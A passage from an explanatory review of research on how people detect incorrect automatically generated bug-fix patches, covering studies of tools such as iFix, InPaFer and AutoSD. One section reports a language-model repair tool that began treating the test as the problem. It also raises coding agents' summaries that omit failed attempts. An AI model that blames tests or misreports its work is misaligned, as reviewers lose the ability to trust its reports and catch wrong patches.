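The two bugs in the table support this objection. The Commons Math function raised an error when a product was at least zero, but it should do so only when the product is above zero. In the version Tao and colleagues print, PAR's patch raises the error if the product is above zero or at least zero. Any number above zero is also at least zero, so the new condition is equivalent to the faulty one. Unless the listing contains a misprint, the patch did not change the function's behavior, yet the developers ranked it almost level with the reference fix, while the students ranked it well below.

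The Rhino bug was a crash that occurred when the program looked up an item at position −1 in a table. In simplified form, the faulty code was:

```
if lhs == undefined:
    lhs = strings[position]
```

PAR's patch checks the position before looking up the item:

```
if lhs == undefined:
    if 0 <= position < len(strings):
        lhs = strings[position]
```

GenProg's patch removes the lookup altogether, so the program no longer finds the item even when the position is valid:

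```
if lhs == undefined:
    lhs = default_value(lhs)
```

For one bug, the developers preferred GenProg's patch to PAR's, while the students strongly preferred PAR's. Across all five bugs, the students also distinguished the two tools more clearly than the developers did. The participants were ranking acceptability, and the developers may have given more weight to style, so this doesn't establish that students are better judges. But it also doesn't support the idea that professional experience makes up for not knowing the project.

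Monperrus also argues that some patches have no correct ranking. Suppose a failing test uses the value 2, and two patches both make it pass. One runs an extra function only when `x` is 2, and the other runs it whenever `x` is 2 or less. If nothing specifies what should happen below 2, a reviewer might prefer the first patch because it changes less, or the second because it treats 2 as a boundary rather than an exception. Monperrus's research group couldn't agree. A project's developers might be able to settle the question, but only if they know what the program should do with values below 2.

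One reply to Monperrus is that the rankings did contain some information about correctness. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, participants given the preferred patches made correct repairs 71% of the time, compared with 33% for those given the other patches. However, the experiment used only five pairs of patches, and GenProg's were badly wrong. The students in Eladawy and colleagues' experiment also rated correct patches above overfitting ones, although they too were new to the code. Unlike the people who ranked PAR's patches, they had spent time trying to repair the bug and could run the tests.

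Tao and colleagues excluded people who knew the projects because they couldn't have separated the benefit of a patch from the benefit of that knowledge. They also point out that developers often have to work on unfamiliar code because of deadlines or staff shortages. An experiment with outsiders is realistic for those reviews, though it shows little about a project's regular reviewers.

Neither reply shows how much project knowledge helps reviewers find errors. METR's maintainers had that knowledge when they reviewed coding agents' patches, but METR did not give the same patches to outsiders. An experiment would have to give both groups the same patches, and include errors that take project knowledge to find, such as the condition on PHP's variable `ht`, as well as errors that anyone could find in the changed lines. Maintainers should have a large advantage on the first kind and little on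 the second.

### Why so little evidence exists

Research on program repair has rarely involved people. In *Let's Talk With Developers, Not About Developers*, Winter, Nowack and colleagues reviewed 260 studies from a bibliography that ran to the end of 2019. Only 17 (6.5%) had human participants, and in 11 of those most participants were students or Mechanical Turk workers. One had a single participant. Most of the 17 tested a tool that the researchers running the study had just built, so the main question was whether the tool helped, not who used it well.

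One of the 17 studies found a difference between groups. It involved 263 undergraduates and 37 teaching assistants, and Winter and colleagues report that access to the repair tool made the assistants faster and the students slower. Expertise may therefore affect how efficiently people use a generated patch, but speed doesn't show whether they noticed incorrect patches.

Even studies that recruit people with varied experience often can't compare them by experience level. Zhang and colleagues sorted their 20 students into four levels of experience, then spread each level across five groups that received different aids. This made the groups comparable but left each with only about one person per level. Le and colleagues recruited junior and senior developers to check researchers' labels, but did not publish separate accuracy figures for juniors and seniors. The original answers might show whether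 the seniors agreed with the majority more often.

The patches in these comparisons also came from older repair tools, which give little or no explanation of their changes. A coding agent usually describes what it changed and why. A good description could help a novice understand the bug, but a confident description of the wrong cause could mislead them further. A reviewer who knows the project would be better able to notice the mistake.

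## Errors that show when the program runs but not in the code change

A reviewer who doesn't know a project may still catch an error if they can see what the patched program does. If they catch it only with that information, others missed it at least partly because they lacked it. Researchers have tested this by showing people values from inside the running program, asking them questions about its behaviour, and giving them written explanations.

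### An overflow with 33 plausible patches

Apache Commons Math has a function for the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether the values in one sample tend to be higher than those in another. This is part of it in simplified form:

```
int n1n2prod = n1 * n2
double EU = n1n2prod / 2.0
double VarU = n1n2prod * (n1 + n2 + 1) / 12.0
double z = (Umin - EU) / sqrt(VarU)
return 2 * normal_probability(z)
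```

`n1` and `n2` are the sample sizes, and the function returns a p-value. The failing test uses two samples of 1,500 values and expects a p-value above 0.1. The first line gives 2,250,000, which fits in an `int`, Java's usual type for whole numbers. The third line multiplies this by 3,001, giving about 6.75 billion, which exceeds the `int` limit of 2,147,483,647. The result overflows to a negative number, so its square root and the p-value are both invalid.

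In *Show Me Why It's Correct*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that the repair tool CURE produced 33 plausible patches for this bug. They count one as correct. It changes only the type of `n1n2prod`, from `int` to `double`, which can hold much larger numbers. Working through the formula shows what this patch and four others do in the failing test:

| New first line | Value of `n1n2prod` | p-value |
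|---|---|---|
| `double n1n2prod = n1*n2` (counted as correct) | 2,250,000 | Valid, above 0.1 |
| `double n1n2prod = n1*(n2+n2)/2.0` | 2,250,000 | The same |
| `double n1n2prod = n2*(n1+n2+1)/2.0` | 2,250,750 | Almost the same |
| `int n1n2prod = 2*(n1+n2+1)` | 6,002 | 2 |
| `int n1n2prod = n1*2*2` | 6,000 | 2 |

The last two patches return a p-value of 2. No probability can exceed 1, but the test passes because 2 is above 0.1. Anyone who saw this value would reject the patches, but someone reading only the code would have to calculate it. The third patch comes close to the right answer only because the two samples are the same size. For samples of 10 and 1,000 values, the product should be 10,000, but this patch computes 505,500.

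Even the patch counted as correct is incomplete by the strict definition. It multiplies two `int` values before converting the result, so it still overflows when each sample has at least 46,341 values. The values recorded during the failing test would not reveal this.

### How iFix groups patches and compares their values

Wang, Zhao and colleagues built iFix, a code editor extension, to make such comparisons easier. It first sorts the patches into at most five groups, based on how many edits it takes to turn the text of one patch into another. It shows the most typical patch from each group, starting with those closest to the faulty code. The user can open a group to see similar patches or dismiss the whole group.

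iFix then runs the failing test on the faulty program and on the patched versions. It starts at the patched line, finds the variables whose values depend on it, and continues through the calling functions up to the test. For the overflow, this leads from `n1n2prod` to `EU`, `VarU` and the square root. A table lists these values in rows, with one column for the faulty program and one for each patch, and colours mark the differences. The user can see that `VarU` is negative only in the faulty program, work out that a number has overflowed, and look for a patch that deals with that.

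Matching values between patches is harder in a loop, where the same line runs many times. For one bug in Apache Commons Lang, one patch always reads the character at position 0, while another uses the loop's counter as the position. The counter starts at 0, so both patches read the same character on the first pass. iFix numbers the passes and shows the second pass, where the patches read different characters.

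### Twenty-eight programmers try iFix

Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested iFix with 20 students and 8 professional developers. Each person worked on three of four bugs: one with iFix, one with a plain list of patches, and one with InPaFer, an older tool that has users answer questions about the program. They had 20 minutes per bug and could run tests and inspect values with a debugger.

| Method | Chose a correct patch | Average time | Felt confident in their choice |
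|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 20 of 28 | 11.8 minutes | 7 |
| InPaFer | 26 of 28 | 11.1 minutes | 10 |
| iFix | 28 of 28 | 7.5 minutes | 21 |

The paper reports that iFix raised the success rate by 40% relative to the plain list and by 8% relative to InPaFer. These gains equal 29 and 7 percentage points, and the 7-point difference amounts to two people. iFix also cut the average time by 36% and 33%, respectively, and both reductions were statistically significant. The paper also reports that the median confidence rating was 50% higher than with the plain list and 20% higher than with InPaFer.

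These results don't give a miss rate. The researchers asked participants to identify the correct patch in a list that contained one, so nobody had to reject every patch. They counted both choosing a wrong patch and running out of time as failures.

The people with the plain list could have found the same values with the debugger, but only 9 of the 28 used it. The other 19 read the code line by line. With iFix, 27 of the 28 never opened the debugger. So some people may miss an error because finding the relevant values takes too much work, even when they have a debugger. The values also helped people confirm a good choice. With the plain list, 21 participants kept comparing patches after they had noticed the correct one. With InPaFer, 16 did so, and these extra comparisons took 3.4 minutes on average.

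*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Some participants saw live runtime values while they checked AI-written code, and others did not. All six failures came from the group without the values. In three cases, the participant accepted a suggestion that was only mostly correct, and one of these participants never ran the code. In the other three, the participant ran out of time while checking a suggestion. With so few failures, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.206 for each task).

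### Errors that the failing test doesn't reveal

Runtime values are most useful for detecting fixes made in the wrong place. When `find` crashed because a pattern was missing, the patch added a guard that stopped the crash. A table of runtime values would show that the pattern was still missing.

Variable values from a test run are less useful for detecting conditions that are right only for the tested inputs. The fee function's failing test uses an order of 50 with a weight of 2. The variable `fee` ends up as 0 with the correct patch, but also with patches that check the weight, lower the limit to 40 or delete the rule. Only the patch that returns 0 at the end looks different, because `fee` is still 8 just before the return. A reviewer needs a different input to expose the other three incorrect patches.

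iFix also handles only patches that change a single place in the code, so it couldn't display many of the changes that coding agents make.

### Questions about what the program should do

*Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2020) presents InPaFer, a tool that asks questions about patches instead of showing all their runtime values. It asks whether a particular function should change, whether a line should run during the failing test, or whether a variable should have a certain value. After each answer, it removes the patches that don't fit.

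For example, a Commons Math function returns 0 for a list with a single value and passes longer lists to a second function, which contains the fault. One wrong patch returns 0 for lists of five values, and another for every list of odd length. InPaFer prompts the user to say whether the line that sets the result to 0 should run in the failing test. Answering "no" removes both patches, and to answer, the user only has to know that the line is meant for single values.

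The researchers first simulated a user who always answers correctly and tested InPaFer on 8,654 patches for 85 bugs. For 42 of the bugs, InPaFer removed every wrong patch and kept any correct ones, after about three questions per bug. For 20 bugs it had no question to ask, mostly because the patches behaved too similarly in the failing test. In one pair of patches for a charting library, the correct patch checks whether the chart's data is missing, and the wrong one compares two constants. Both take the same path through the failing test, so InPaFer can't separate them, but a person reading the code would probably notice the pointless comparison.

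Thirty students then repaired four bugs, with 30 minutes for each. Ten people tried each bug under each condition:

| Bug | Patches supplied | Correct patches among them | Repaired without patches | Repaired with a plain list | Repaired with InPaFer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart 9 | 26 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Math 41 | 48 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Lang 14 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Lang 22 | 24 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
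| All four | | | 24 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

The success rate rose to 97.5%, from 60% with no patches and 70% with the plain list. The published improvements of 62.5% and 39.3% are also relative increases.

The bug Lang 22 shows most clearly how InPaFer's questions protect people from wrong patches. Everyone repaired it without patches, but only half did when given 24 wrong ones. With InPaFer, which could remove all 24, nine of the ten participants succeeded. For another bug, Lang 14, even the wrong patches helped, because they contained part of the right code.

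InPaFer helped less in the iFix experiment. CURE's patches often differ only in small details, and an average of 8.5 patches per bug remained after participants answered every question.

The method also relies on the user knowing the answers. In the simulation, questions about variables' values removed up to 82% of the wrong patches, but the students seldom chose these questions because they were hard to answer. A wrong answer can also remove the correct patch. *Interactive Patch Generation and Suggestion*, a position paper by Gao and Roychoudhury (2020), argues for interactive tools because tracing a bug's cause and a patch's effects is difficult even for experts. Questions make this easier only if they are about behaviour the reviewer already understands.

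### Explanations that come with the patch

AutoSD, a repair tool built on a language model, produces an explanation as it works. The model suggests a cause for the bug, predicts what a debugger should show if that cause is right, and checks the prediction by running the program. AutoSD repeats these steps up to three times before writing a patch, and the reviewer can read the explanation.

*Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) describes a test with 14 students and 6 professional developers. They judged whether patches were correct and could answer "unsure". All 12 patches made the failing test pass, but four were wrong. Each person reviewed six patches, three of them with an explanation. The study has results for individual patches but no overall accuracy for correct and wrong ones. Its description gives this breakdown:

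| Patches | Number | Accuracy rose with an explanation | Accuracy fell with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, for real bugs | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Correct, for real bugs | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| For artificial bugs (four correct, two wrong) | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Only about five people judged each patch with an explanation and about five without one, so one different answer could change a group's accuracy on that patch by 20 percentage points.

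The two declines had different causes. For the real bug, the explanation made people more cautious about a correct patch, and they asked for more information. For the artificial bug, people accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny and answered incorrectly, apparently by approving a wrong patch. An explanation can therefore make reviewers more likely to doubt a correct patch or to approve a wrong one.

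A poor explanation can also help reviewers judge a patch. For one wrong patch, AutoSD's explanation showed that it had failed to confirm any of its hypotheses and had begun to treat the test as the problem. Few participants found this explanation helpful, but those who saw it judged the patch more accurately, perhaps because the weak reasoning made them doubt it. If a coding agent's summary left out its failed attempts, reviewers would not have that reason for doubt.

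Explanations are useful when the reason for a change isn't obvious. For example, one correct patch added a call that converts text to lower case, and its explanation showed that the program had received "Chunked" with a capital letter. But an explanation based on a failing test can't establish what the program should do in other situations. Only one of the six professionals was satisfied with AutoSD's explanations, and some wanted links to specifications or business rules.

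### Inputs on which two versions differ

Reviewers can recognize some errors from an input and its result alone. In *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair*, Noller, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2021) describe a function that copies a given number of characters from one array to another. It crashes if that number exceeds the size of either array. In all three tests, the function should copy three characters, so a patch that never copies more than three characters would pass them all. If a tool reported that the patched function copies only three characters when asked for five, even though both arrays have room for ten, a reviewer would know that the result was wrong.

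Reviewers already have two versions of the program to compare, one from before the patch and one from after. If their outputs differ on an input that used to work, the patch may have caused a regression. An incomplete fix is harder to find this way because both versions can give the same wrong answer, as happens on (50, 10) with the fee patch that checks for a weight of 2. Comparing the patch with another candidate patch could reveal the problem.

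Generated tests of this kind have exposed errors in researchers' own labels, but a difference between two results doesn't show which is right, as in PatchDiff's undecided cases, so someone has to decide. Noller and colleagues surveyed 103 software practitioners and found that 59% were willing to mark generated results as right or wrong, but 72% would look at no more than five patches.

### Where people look for the intended behaviour

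For *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tracked the eye movements of 28 people, mostly students, as they checked and repaired Java code from GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. The participants often looked back and forth between the code and the comments, which contained the instructions given to Copilot. On average, they ran the program for its output 7.5 times per task but used the debugger only 2.4 times.

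In a zoo program, Copilot gave lions the wrong default conservation status. Running the program can show which status a lion has, but only the written instructions state that it should be "Vulnerable", so it makes sense to both run the program and read the instructions when checking for errors like this.

The researchers told half the participants that Copilot had written the code, and this group fixed 58% of the errors, compared with 45% in the other group (p = 0.042). Of the 14 people who were not told, 11 did not realise where the code came from. Knowing its origin may have made people more careful, since those who knew reported putting in more effort. But every piece of code they checked contained an error, so the experiment couldn't show whether the warning would also make people reject correct code.

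*What Can Program Repair Learn From Code Review?* (Endres, Reiter and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which people were less likely to accept patches labelled as machine-generated, even when a human had written them. The paper recommends that researchers hide a patch's origin when asking people to judge it. For everyday review, no one has measured whether the extra errors caught by labelling patches would outweigh the extra correct patches rejected.

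### Checklists and second reviewers

Endres and colleagues also want repair researchers to adopt checklists and multiple reviewers, which are common in ordinary code review. In 108 of the 253 program repair papers they examined, the researchers had inspected patches themselves, but only 30 of these papers explained how, and only 14 reported using more than one reviewer. Endres and colleagues suggest two or three independent reviewers per patch, including someone who knows the code if possible. They did not test whether this would catch more errors.

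A checklist adds no facts about the program, so it can help only if the reviewer can find the answers to its questions. A reviewer using one might remember to check whether a patch disables a feature, whether the program still raises the right errors, or whether a bad value can still reach other code, but wouldn't learn from it that samples of 46,341 values cause an overflow or what an unclear bug report meant. Checklists also made no significant difference in Braz and colleagues' experiment once reviewers knew to focus on security.

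A second reviewer may notice an error that the first missed, but this depends partly on how well the second knows the code. Two newcomers to PHP's source code might both miss the faulty condition on `ht`, which a regular contributor could recognise.
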